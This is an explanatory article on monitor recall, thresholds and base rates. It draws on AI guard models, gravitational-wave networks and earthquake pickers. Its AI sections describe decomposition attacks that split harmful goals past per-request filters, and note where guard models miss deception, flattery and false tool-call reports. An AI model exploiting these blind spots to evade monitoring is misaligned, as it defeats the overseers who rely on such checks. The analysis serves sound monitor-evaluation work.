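# How well automated monitors detect rare, faint and unfamiliar events

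## Recall, thresholds and three ways an event can be hard to detect

An automated monitor scans a stream of data too large for people to read and flags the few cases that deserve a closer look. Astronomers use monitors to search for gravitational waves in the output of interferometers and for planets in the changing brightness of stars, and seismologists use them to search for earthquakes in recordings of ground motion. Developers of AI systems use them to look for unsafe behaviour, such as a language model giving out dangerous information or deceiving its user, or an AI agent (a language model that works in a loop and can operate software) doing something nobody authorised. A monitor that does well on the events its designers had in mind can still miss events that are rare, faint or unfamiliar. Rarity, faintness and unfamiliarity are separate problems with separate remedies, and simple arithmetic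 can distinguish them.

Monitors for AI systems come in a few designs. A guard model is a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as examples. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, rather than the text. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the monitor by reading an agent's transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and returning a suspicion score. The benchmark of Pramod and colleagues uses a scale from 1 to 10. A novelty detector, which most papers call an out-of-distribution detector, scores how unlike the training data an input is, without judging whether it is harmful. *Benchmarking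 and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a guard model's judgement of safety.

### Recall and the false-positive rate

All these monitors, like the scientific detectors, score each case and flag those above a threshold. Recall is the share of real target events that the detector flags. Astronomers call this efficiency or completeness, and other fields call it sensitivity, hit rate or true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are real events.

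Precision depends on the base rate, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows this with two sets of twenty cases. Given ten events and ten harmless cases, a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate flags six events and four harmless cases, so its precision is 60%. Given five events and fifteen harmless cases, the same classifier flags three events and six harmless cases, so its precision drops to 33%.

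A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it, because a monitor that flags everything has 100% recall. The people who run a monitor decide how many false alarms they can review and set the threshold to match. Pramod and colleagues allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, while Feng and colleagues allow 1%. Feng and colleagues also fix the threshold on harmless conversations of the familiar kind before they measure recall on anything else. The two papers' recall figures are not directly comparable, because the second paper uses a stricter threshold.

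Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. However, most of the area comes from false-positive rates that are too high for practical use.

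In privacy research, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple method for guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. The method was right 60% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, but it did no better than chance at every false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it found no members at all. Its above-chance accuracy came entirely from recognising non-members. A detector with a higher AUC than another can also do worse at low false-positive rates, as a pair plotted in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) shows.

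### Two bell curves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out weak signals, supplies the simplest model of a detector. Suppose that the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that the scores of events follow a curve of the same width around a higher mean, N(d,1). The detector flags every case above the threshold z. An event's score is d plus random noise, so the event clears the threshold when the noise exceeds z − d. The chance of that is

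recall = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. The false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(z), so a choice of false-positive rate fixes z, and d then fixes recall.

| False-positive rate | Threshold z | False alarms per million harmless cases | Recall at d = 3 | Recall at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 100,000 | 96% | 39% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 10,000 | 75% | 9% |
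| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 | 24% | 0.3% |

At d = 3 the two curves barely overlap. The AUC in this model is Φ(d/√2), a relation given in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020), so at d = 3 it is 0.98. Despite this high AUC, the detector misses three events in four at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

Rearranging the formula gives d from a pair of measured rates, as Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) calculate d this way in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. A monitor with 75% recall at a 1% false-positive rate and another with 24% recall at 0.01% both have d = 3, so they separate events from harmless cases equally well and differ only in their thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses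 the same separation to describe when language models act.

In this model, no rule for reading the score beats a plain threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at a fixed false-positive rate flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed score if the case is an event divided by its probability if the case is harmless. With two bell curves of equal width, this ratio rises steadily with the score, so a threshold on the score flags the same cases. Detecting more events at the same false-positive rate therefore requires a score with a larger d.

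In practice, the curve for events is rarely the same width as the curve for non-events. Sterchi and colleagues asked 124 airport security officers to rate their confidence that a bag held a prohibited item, and the ratings implied that the scores of dangerous bags spread about twice as widely as those of harmless bags. A possible reason is that some prohibited items are much easier to see than others. If the event curve in the table were twice as wide, recall for a mean of 3 would fall from 63% at a false-positive rate of 1% to 36% at 0.01%, whereas with equal widths it falls from 75% to 24%. For a mean of 1, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% would be 25% instead of 9%. The table therefore shows the direction and rough size of each effect, but a real monitor should not be expected to match its figures. A single recall figure for a mixed class of events can also average over some that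 the detector nearly always catches and some that it nearly always misses.

### Rare events

Rarity alone does not change a software monitor's recall. If bad transcripts fall from 10,000 in a million to 10 in a million and the threshold stays the same, a monitor with d = 3 and a false-positive rate of 1% still catches three quarters of them. But its precision falls sharply. With only 10 bad transcripts in a million, the monitor catches 7 or 8 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. People, unlike software, do respond to rarity. Sterchi and colleagues cite experiments in which participants flagged fewer bags, both dangerous and harmless, when dangerous bags were uncommon.

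The AUC does not reflect this because, like recall, it does not depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that try to predict violent crime, shows how precision falls while the AUC stays at 0.70. Precision is about 70% when half the people assessed go on to commit violence, about 25% when a tenth do, and about 10% when 3% do.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. An intrusion detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If recall fell to 70% at the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be genuine, so precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than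 on recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it was still unclear how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

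So rarity costs recall indirectly, by forcing a stricter threshold. Take the 10 bad transcripts again. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% the reviewers face about 100 false alarms, which a small team could read, and the monitor catches 2 or 3. If they insist that half of all flags be real, the threshold has to rise to about 5.1 and recall falls to about 2%. To keep recall at 75% with the same precision, d would have to be 5. (These last figures lean on the far tail of the bell curve, where real scores are least likely to follow it.)

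How strict the threshold should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *ScopeJudge* (2026) evaluates language models that check a hacking agent's actions before they run. A miss lets a forbidden action go ahead, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. Low precision is therefore tolerable for a while, but after enough false alarms the human may start to approve everything.

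Rarity also leaves developers with few examples to learn from or test on. Suppose a laboratory has collected ten real cases of some misbehaviour and its monitor catches seven. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 35% to 93%, so the monitor could be poor or excellent. Setting a strict threshold also requires many harmless cases. Feng and colleagues reserve 2,160 familiar harmless conversations for testing. A threshold that flags 1% of them depends on only the 20 or so highest-scoring conversations, and the set is too small for setting a threshold at 0.01%.

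When real events are scarce, researchers can inject artificial ones into real or simulated data and check whether the detector finds them. Sterchi and colleagues merged images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of ordinary luggage. In one experiment, 64 of the 128 bags held a planted item. This method can supply as many test cases as researchers want, but the measured recall applies to real events only to the extent that the artificial ones resemble them.

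### Faint events

Salience is how strongly an event stands out from the ordinary material around it. In physical data it is the signal-to-noise ratio. A faint event has low salience, which the model represents as a small d. The last column of the table shows that when d falls from 3 to 1 at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall drops from 75% to 9%. Faintness and a strict threshold compound each other, so at a false-positive rate of 0.01% the monitor finds only about one in 300 events with d = 1.

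Text has no physical noise, but signals in it can still be faint. In what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into small requests that each look harmless and pass a filter. A monitor that scores one request at a time has almost no evidence to use. One that combines evidence can do much better. If nine steps each carry a weak signal with d = 1, and the noise in each is independent of the others, the sum of their scores has d = 3. This gain depends on most of the steps carrying some signal, and averaging over a long, mostly harmless text can make a conspicuous passage faint. If every request is truly harmless on its own, the evidence lies in how the requests fit together, and adding their separate scores will not reveal it.

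### Unfamiliar events

A conspicuous event can still score low if the detector never learned to measure what makes it conspicuous. Each case can be represented as a point in a space with many dimensions, where harmless cases form a cloud with the same noise in every direction. A detector with a linear score learns to measure how far a case lies from the centre along one direction, the direction in which the training events lay. If an event lies 3 units from the centre, at an angle θ to the learned direction, only the part of its displacement along that direction counts, so d = 3 cos θ.

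At 0 degrees, d is 3 and recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is 75%, as before. At 60 degrees, d is 1.5 and recall is 20%. At 90 degrees, d is 0 and recall is 1%, so the detector flags the event as often as it flags a harmless case. Beyond 90 degrees, the event scores lower than harmless cases, and recall falls below the false-positive rate.

A faint event and an unfamiliar one can thus have the same d, but strengthening them affects recall differently. Doubling the displacement to 6 units brings recall at 60 degrees back up to 75%. At 90 degrees, even a displacement of 100 units would not improve recall.

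Feng and colleagues found a pattern like this inside a trained guard model. When they reduced its activations to a few main dimensions, familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along a single line. Some new kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery of the user, also lay along that line. Others were far from it, including writing insecure code and misleading the user about the assistant's tool calls.

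A novelty detector measures distance from the centre without regard to direction, so it can detect events in any direction, but its score also includes noise from every direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a plain distance score catches 55% of events 3 units from the centre when there are two equally noisy dimensions, but only about 5% when there are 100. The detector also doesn't measure harm, so it flags unusual harmless cases as readily as unusual dangerous ones.

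"Outside the training distribution" usually describes inputs unlike the examples a detector learned from, and it covers two situations that need different tests. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates semantic shift, in which a new kind of content appears, from background shift, in which the content stays the same but its surroundings change. For instance, book and film reviews use much the same words of praise, but the rest of their vocabulary is quite different. In physical data, a new sensor or site may change the background. For a monitor, a new kind of event is a semantic shift. It lowers recall on that event but doesn't change the harmless cases, so the old false-positive rate still holds.

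A changed background moves the harmless scores as well. Suppose that every score, for events and harmless cases alike, rises by 1, while the threshold stays where it gave a false-positive rate of 1%. For d = 3, recall rises from 75% to 95%, but the false-positive rate rises to 9%, or about 92,000 flags per million harmless cases. If every score falls by 1 instead, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04% and recall to 37%. In both cases d is still 3, so a new threshold would restore the original recall and false-positive rate.

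Feng and colleagues tested one change of background with 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their guard model flagged none of them. After they added a novelty detector, the combined monitor flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar harmless conversations. A general fall in scores would also produce the guard model's apparently better result. A true flag rate of 1% would give about five flags in 500 on average, and the test included no harmful Swahili conversations that could show whether recall had fallen too.

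## Gravitational-wave networks trained on loud or faint signals

Two black holes that orbit each other closely lose energy as gravitational waves, spiral inwards and merge. The waves stretch and squeeze space very slightly, and an interferometer measures this by comparing laser beams sent down two long arms. A merger appears in its output as a brief oscillation that rises in frequency and strength and then stops. The signal from a heavy pair stays in the detector's frequency range for less than a second, while the signal from a light pair can stay for about 12 seconds. Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi (2026), in *Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, count more than 200 detections since the first in September 2015. Most of the signals are far weaker than the noise.

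Gravitational-wave searches are good for studying how well monitors detect faint events, because signal strength is exactly defined and researchers can inject simulated signals of any strength.

### Matched filtering

General relativity predicts the waveform of a merger from the masses and spins of the two objects. A matched-filter search computes a large set of these waveforms in advance, called templates, and slides each one along the data. At every moment it measures how closely the data and the template agree, giving less weight to frequencies at which the detector is noisy. For data s and a template h, the result is

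ρ = (s|h) / √(h|h),

where (a|b) multiplies a and b at each frequency, divides by the noise power there and adds up the results. In Gaussian noise alone, ρ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain a signal identical to the template, the mean rises to √(h|h), which is the signal's optimal signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. For one known waveform arriving at a known time, the SNR is therefore the d of the two bell curves, and no other test does better at the same false-positive rate.

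Astronomers don't know a signal's waveform or arrival time in advance, so they compare the data with hundreds of thousands or even millions of templates. The templates are spaced closely enough that a signal in the covered range loses only a few per cent of its SNR. Searching with so many templates also produces many noise values, and the highest is far above a typical one, so the detection threshold has to rise. In practice, these searches reliably detect most signals only above an SNR of about 8.

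Real noise also contains glitches, short bursts of interference that can match a template by accident. Many search programs therefore add a consistency test, which splits the template into frequency bands and checks that each band contributes its predicted share of the signal.

A neural network replaces the template bank with a single trained classifier. The attraction is mainly speed. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) estimates that trained networks can work through data about a thousand times faster than the detectors record it, on 16 processor cores. Early networks seemed to match matched filtering, but their developers had tested them only at false-alarm probabilities down to 1 in 1,000. (A false-alarm probability is the false-positive rate for separate segments of data. A false-alarm rate counts false alarms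 per month of continuous data.)

### Fifteen ways to train one network

In *Training Strategies for Deep Learning Gravitational-Wave Searches*, Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues (2021) changed only the loudness of the signals used to train one of those early networks. The network reads one second of data from a single detector and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its training set held 100,000 simulated signals from mergers of non-spinning black holes, each of 10 to 50 solar masses, added to simulated Gaussian noise, and 100,000 segments of noise alone. The researchers stored every signal at an SNR of 1, so they could set its loudness during training by multiplying it by the SNR they wanted.

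Schäfer and colleagues compared 15 training strategies. Ten used curriculum learning, starting with very loud signals, at SNRs of 90 to 100, and moving down in steps towards an SNR of 5. These ten differed in the size of the steps and in what triggered the next one. The other five used the same SNR or range of SNRs throughout. Three used a single SNR of 8, 15 or 30, and two drew SNRs from a range of 5 to 15 or 5 to 100. For each strategy, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting points to keep a lucky start from deciding the comparison. They repeated the work in a second software library and got almost identical results.

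To measure recall, they ran each network on 400,000 segments of pure noise and set the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. They then counted how many of 10,000 test signals scored above the threshold at SNRs from 3 to 30, in steps of 3.

Once training had settled, every strategy that included faint signals gave similar results. Recall was 90% to 94% at an SNR of 9 and 24% to 33% at an SNR of 6, which correspond to a d of about 5 and 3 respectively in the model of two bell curves. At an SNR of 12 and above, these networks found every signal. The networks trained only at SNR 15 or only at SNR 30 did worse, and did not reach full recall until SNRs of 15 and 21 respectively.

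Training on faint signals carried over to loud ones, but the reverse was not true. A network trained at SNR 8 had the highest recall of any network at SNR 9 and still found every loud signal, including those at SNR 30, nearly four times as loud as anything in its training set.

A likely reason is that loud signals are too easy to detect. At an SNR of 30, many crude features separate signals from noise, so training can stop improving the network long before it finds the best feature. The linear detector described earlier shows how large the effect could be. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector whose learned direction is wrong by 75 degrees still catches practically every event 30 units from the centre, but only about 1.5% of events 6 units away. With the right direction, it would catch 99% of the fainter events. The error would therefore cause many misses in training on faint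 examples, but almost none in training on loud ones.

The failure matters because most real signals are faint. A signal's SNR is inversely proportional to its source's distance, while the volume of space grows with the cube of the distance. So if mergers are spread evenly through space, seven in eight signals with an SNR above 6 have an SNR below 12.

The order in which the networks saw loud and faint signals mattered much less than which signals they saw. Two earlier groups had disagreed about whether curriculum learning helps. Schäfer and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to final recall and often slowed training. Strategies that introduced faint signals early reached their best recall early. Those that waited for progress to stall before each step were slowest, and some needed 400 passes through the training data instead of 200. Among the strategies that included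 faint signals, training on the full SNR range of 5 to 100 gave the lowest recall, 24% at SNR 6 and 90% at SNR 9. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend training on a fixed range of faint signals from the start.

Training examples should not be too faint, because below some level an example labelled "signal" is in effect noise with the wrong label. The researchers used no examples below an SNR of 5, roughly the lowest SNR a signal can have in one detector for astronomers to confidently tell it from noise when several detectors see it.

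### When noise gets the maximum score

In the second failure, the recall of some networks at a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 suddenly dropped to zero as training continued. The drop occurred at every SNR at once, so a network that had detected every signal at an SNR of 30 now detected none.

The cause lay in the last step of the calculation. The network's final layer produces two numbers, x₀ for "signal" and x₁ for "noise". A function called softmax then turns them into a score:

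score = 1 / (1 + e^(x₁ − x₀)).

Mathematically, the score can approach 1 but never reach it. However, the networks used 32-bit numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits. Once x₀ exceeds x₁ by about 17, the exponential term is too small to change the 1 in the denominator, and the computer rounds the score to exactly 1.

As training continued, the differences between x₀ and x₁ grew, and a few segments of pure noise crossed the limit. With 400,000 noise segments and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 40th-highest noise score. Once 40 noise segments score exactly 1, the threshold is also 1, and no signal can score above it.

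At a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is the 400th-highest noise score. That score was still below 1, so recall looked normal, and the tests in the earlier papers could not have revealed the problem. Accuracy, the share of all segments that a network classifies correctly, would not have revealed it either, because 40 mistakes in 400,000 change it by 0.01 percentage points. Training also does little to prevent such mistakes. In the formula that Schäfer and colleagues used, the penalty for a noise segment with a score of 1 is about 14, so 40 such segments raise the average penalty over 400,000 segments by little more than 0.001.

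Schäfer and colleagues fixed this by removing the last step, softmax, from the trained networks and using the difference x₀ − x₁ as the score. A larger difference always means a larger softmax score, so the ranking stays the same, except that segments formerly tied at 1 now have different scores. The networks needed no retraining, and the drops to zero disappeared under all 15 strategies.

Using higher-precision numbers helped less. The networks still worked at three false alarms a month, but the calculation was much slower. Even with 128-bit numbers, the score was exactly 1 when the difference exceeded 45, as it did for some noise segments.

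The repair mattered most on continuous data. The researchers moved the one-second window along a month of simulated noise in steps of a tenth of a second, producing about 26 million segments. With softmax in place, roughly a thousand false alarms had the maximum score, so the search found nothing at false-alarm rates below about a thousand a month. Searches that send alerts to astronomers generally announce only candidates with a false-alarm rate of about one a month or less. With the repair, the networks worked down to that rate.

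Schäfer and colleagues compared the networks with a matched-filter search that used 598 templates, running it on the same month of data. They measured each search by its sensitive distance, the radius of a sphere whose volume equals the volume of space searched multiplied by the share of signals found. At 100,000 or more false alarms a month, the searches performed equally well. At stricter thresholds matched filtering was more sensitive, but under most training strategies the networks reached at least 91.5% of its sensitive distance. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so 91.5% of the distance is 77% of the volume, and these networks would find at most about 23% fewer mergers if mergers were evenly spread through space.

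Later projects have dealt with saturation directly. Mobilia and colleagues, for example, kept a score between 0 and 1 but checked that no noise sample reached 1 in any of their tests.

### Changed noise

All of these results come from one simulated detector with Gaussian noise. The noise spectrum, which is the noise power at each frequency, was the same in training and testing, but real spectra drift over time. Schäfer and colleagues tested three departures from the training spectrum, still in simulated noise.

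The researchers first raised the noise power by 5% at every frequency. The sensitive distance fell by about 2.4%, as expected from the louder noise alone. They then changed the shape of the spectrum by an amount taken from variations in real detector data, and sensitivity fell to about the same level at rates below 100 false alarms a month.

The third test changed how the data were prepared. Before data reach the network, a program "whitens" them by dividing each frequency by its expected noise level, so that the noise has equal power at all frequencies. When the researchers whitened the data with the wrong spectrum, in what they considered a realistic worst case, sensitivity dropped by as much as 20%. If that figure refers to the distance at which the network can detect signals, the volume of space it covers would shrink by about half. The network tolerated new noise fairly well as long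 as the whitening used an up-to-date spectrum of that noise.

Real noise proved much harder. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer and Zelenka, 2022) reports the first mock data challenge for machine-learning searches, in which research groups ran their programs on the same test data. The easiest of its four datasets contained non-spinning black holes of 10 to 50 solar masses in Gaussian noise with a known spectrum. The hardest included spinning black holes as light as 7 solar masses, in real noise from the third observing run of LIGO, the pair of American detectors at Hanford and Livingston. At one false alarm a month, the best machine-learning searches reached up to 95% of the sensitive distance of matched filtering in simulated noise, but only 70% in real noise. Those distances correspond to 86% and 34% of the volume that matched filtering covers.

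The ranking again depended on the false-alarm threshold. At more than 200 false alarms a month, some of the machine-learning searches beat the traditional ones on some datasets, but they were far behind at the lower rate astronomers need.

Noise may not explain the whole gap, because the hardest dataset also had longer and more varied signals than the easiest. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* notes that the signals in the challenge lasted up to about 12 seconds, while training inputs were one second long.

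### Sage and the signals that training neglects

*Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (Nagarajan and Messenger, 2025) describes 11 sources of learning bias, including short inputs. Nagarajan and Messenger use "learning bias" to mean that a network extracts less of the available information from some signals than from others with the same SNR. Several of the biases make it harder to detect light black holes, whose signals last longest.

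A one-second input cuts off most of a 12-second signal, so what remains is fainter. Long signals are also rare in training. If researchers draw the two masses uniformly between 7 and 50 solar masses, a seemingly neutral choice, only 4.6% of the signals last more than four seconds and only 0.22% last more than eight. Standard networks are also worse at connecting features that are far apart in time, so they would learn long signals more slowly even if these were common.

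Other biases come from the noise. The training set may contain too few examples of a particular kind of glitch, or its noise may differ from the noise in the test. Some earlier projects trained on more signals than noise, which raises recall but also produces more false alarms.

The usual measure of success can hide these failures. In the mock data challenge, the sensitive volume weights each detection according to its chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that largely determines how fast the signal rises in pitch. A signal with half the maximum chirp mass has a weight of 0.18. A network can therefore miss many light pairs, detect a few more heavy ones and have a larger sensitive distance than a search that finds more signals in total.

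Nagarajan and Messenger built a search called Sage to counter all these biases together. It reads 12 seconds of data from both LIGO detectors. Its training signals start at an SNR of 5 and are mostly faint, with 99% below about 15, because an even spread of SNRs had biased the network against faint signals. This agrees with Schäfer and colleagues' recommendation, this time in real noise. Sage also avoids the saturation problem by ranking candidates with a score that has not been compressed to between 0 and 1.

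The researchers took noise from about 160 days of data from each detector. They paired random stretches from the two detectors and, in 40% of cases, "recoloured" the noise by giving it a spectrum measured at another time. This made the noise far more varied than the original recordings.

In the challenge's month of real noise, at one false alarm a month, Sage found 11.2% more injected signals than the entry from PyCBC, a widely used matched-filter program. Both programs found the same 3,344 signals, Sage alone found another 946, and PyCBC alone found another 513.

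There are several reasons to treat this gain with caution. It comes from a version whose training noise was recoloured with spectra measured in the test month. A version that used only spectra from the training period found fewer signals than PyCBC even though its sensitive distance was larger, which is the distortion Nagarajan and Messenger had warned about. They acknowledge a mild overlap between training and test data, but report that a broader range of spectra helps even when those spectra do not match the test. They also chose among five saved versions of each network by counting detections on the test data, while PyCBC ran in a standard configuration that was not tuned to the masses in the test.

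In another experiment, Nagarajan and Messenger separated the effect of real noise from that of longer signals. They trained Sage with many more long signals than usual. Its recall was then very similar to PyCBC's across the full mass range in simulated Gaussian noise, but significantly lower with the same signals in real noise. The training data now had fewer short signals from heavy pairs, and the network became worse at rejecting noise. They recovered part of the loss by training first on the usual mixture and then gradually adding long signals.

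### How much one month can mislead

A single month of noise is also a small sample. In *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*, Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary between month-long tests. They built 28 test sets and used the same unchanged network for all of them. The network was AresGW, whose predecessor had led the challenge on real noise.

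In one group of ten sets, the noise stayed the same and the injected signals changed. In another, the signals stayed the same and the noise changed. The numbers of signals found were:

| False alarms per month | New signals, same noise | Same signals, new noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,852–2,949 | 1,668–3,470 |
| 10 | 3,778–3,921 | 3,565–4,361 |
| 100 | 5,261–5,459 | 5,167–5,462 |

Each set held about 95,700 injected signals, most of them too faint for AresGW to find at any of these thresholds.

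Changing the noise had little effect on how many signals the network found at 100 false alarms a month, but at one a month it found twice as many of the same signals in one set of noise as in another. The threshold at that lower rate depends on the one or two highest-scoring noise events of the month, so a single unusual glitch can raise it and lower recall for all faint signals.

A real merger mislabelled as noise can also raise the detection threshold, which makes the measured recall too low. The challenge's organisers had removed the mergers listed in one catalogue from their noise recordings, but later searches found others. One of these, recorded on 11 May 2019, received a very high score from AresGW and counted as a false alarm. After Koloniari and colleagues removed the known real events, the number of injected signals that AresGW found in the challenge's test month rose from 2,892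 to 3,475. They attribute most of the increase to removing that one event.

This affects the comparisons with Sage, which used the same month. Nagarajan and Messenger report that Sage found about 48% more signals than AresGW. Against the corrected AresGW count, the lead would be about 23% if Sage's own count stayed the same, which nobody has checked. Sage's 11.2% lead over PyCBC is also small compared with the variation between test sets, since the standard deviation for AresGW was about a fifth of the mean. Sage and PyCBC ran on the same noise, so some of that variation should cancel out, but not all of it will, because different programs give their highest scores to different glitches. Nagarajan and Messenger retrained Sage with different random starting points, but they tested it on the same month each time.

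Sensitive distance was much steadier. Removing the real events changed it by about 1%, and its standard deviation across the ten noise sets was about 3% of the mean. Koloniari and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the number of detections, over many test sets, because sensitive distance, though steadier, gives little weight to light black holes.

### Signals missing from the template bank

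Matched filtering can also miss unfamiliar signals. If no template resembles a signal, its measured SNR drops. The consistency test, which removes glitches, can then reject the real signal because its power does not fall in the expected frequency bands.

Mobilia and colleagues examined this with a deliberately narrow bank of 5,448 templates, which varied only in chirp mass and assumed two equal, non-spinning objects on circular orbits. They stacked the templates' outputs into an image, with time on one axis and templates on the other, and trained a network to recognise the pattern a signal leaves there. Even a signal that matches the templates poorly leaves some pattern across many of them.

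The test signals had features that the template bank lacked, such as elongated orbits, strong spins or a wobbling orbital plane. Some of the noise contained artificial glitches. At a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, the network found about 30% of the signals, compared with 13% for matched filtering with the consistency test and 0.6% without it. For elongated orbits, at false-alarm probabilities above 2%, matched filtering found fewer signals with the consistency test than without it.

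The network's advantage depended on the kind of signal. On signals with extra overtones, it did slightly worse than matched filtering with the consistency test, and its recall for each kind of signal closely followed how loud that kind was. On ordinary signals in Gaussian noise without glitches, it also did worse than matched filtering, partly because the researchers had compressed the images to save computing power. All these tests used simulated noise, and the matched-filter search used for comparison was simpler than the programs that observatories run.

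More importantly, only the template bank lacked these kinds of signal. The network had trained on examples of every kind in its test. Its result shows that a network can learn to find such signals once researchers have simulated them, but not how well it would detect a kind missing from its training set.

To find signals that nobody has modelled, observatories run a separate search for excess power that appears in several detectors at the same time. This search needs no template, much as a novelty detector needs no examples of harm, but it is less sensitive than matched filtering where accurate waveforms exist.

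## Earthquake detectors applied to new regions and unusual tremors

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shake it from side to side and travel more slowly. A seismic phase picker scans a station's recording of ground motion and marks the arrival times of P and S waves, which seismologists call picks. A second program, the associator, looks for picks at several stations that could all have come from one earthquake, and discards those that fit no common source.

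The classic detector, STA/LTA, needs no training examples. It compares the average size of the ground motion over a short recent window with the average over a longer one, and reports the arrival of a seismic wave when the ratio jumps. Neural networks learn from recordings in which analysts have marked the arrivals by hand. The largest collections hold millions of marked arrivals, but each collection comes from particular places, instruments and distances, so recordings from elsewhere may differ from those the network was trained on.

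### Six networks on eight datasets

In *Which picker fits my data?*, Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021) trained six published networks on each of eight datasets. They tested every trained network on held-out recordings from its own dataset and on the other datasets. Six datasets contain earthquakes recorded by stations in the same region, such as Italy, southern California or northern Chile. The other two, GEOFON and NEIC, consist mostly of distant earthquakes, whose waves may have travelled thousands of kilometres. The datasets range in size from 13,400 to more than 8 million recordings.

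In the detection test, each network scored 30-second windows for whether they contained the start of an earthquake's first arrival. The table gives the AUC for four of the networks. The first two columns of figures are averages over four regional datasets, and the rest are for GEOFON.

| Network | Regional: same dataset | Regional: different dataset | GEOFON: trained on GEOFON | GEOFON: trained on regional data | GEOFON: regional training, adjusted sampling rate (best result) |
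|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseNet | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 or less | 0.87 |
| EQTransformer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 or less | 0.85 |
| GPD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 or less | 0.91 |
| DPP | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 or less | 0.77 |

Moving to a new region lowered these networks' AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. Münchmeyer and colleagues call this mild, but it may not be at a strict threshold. In the model of two bell curves, PhaseNet's drop from about 0.965 to 0.947 would reduce recall from about 59% to 48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Switching from nearby to distant earthquakes lowered AUC far more. EQTransformer's drop from 0.99 to 0.75 would reduce recall from nearly 80% to less than 9% at the same false-positive rate.

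The models' ability to tell P waves from S waves transferred less well to new data than their ability to detect earthquakes. Münchmeyer and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for guessing. On recordings from southern California, EQTransformer scored 0.96 after training on that dataset and 0.89 after training on STEAD, a collection from many regions. PhaseNet fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and GPD from 0.93 to 0.51. EQTransformer uses a minute of data, while the other two base each prediction on about four seconds. A longer window includes more of the wave train, which probably helps when the details of a single arrival differ from those in the training data.

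Transfer also depended on the training data, and networks trained on STEAD or on INSTANCE, an Italian dataset, did best. Münchmeyer and colleagues attribute this to variety, since STEAD covers many regions and Italy has several kinds of earthquake. Both datasets have more than a million P picks, but the southern Californian dataset has more, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Networks transferred worse when trained on the small Chilean dataset or on one whose arrival times were calculated instead of picked by an analyst.

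Testing on other datasets also exposed a shortcut. In the NEIC recordings, the arrival always falls at the same position in the 60-second window. EQTransformer takes the whole window as input, so it could learn that position without learning much about earthquakes. Its average timing error for P waves on NEIC was 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds or more for the other networks. On other datasets, the NEIC-trained EQTransformer did considerably worse than other networks trained on NEIC.

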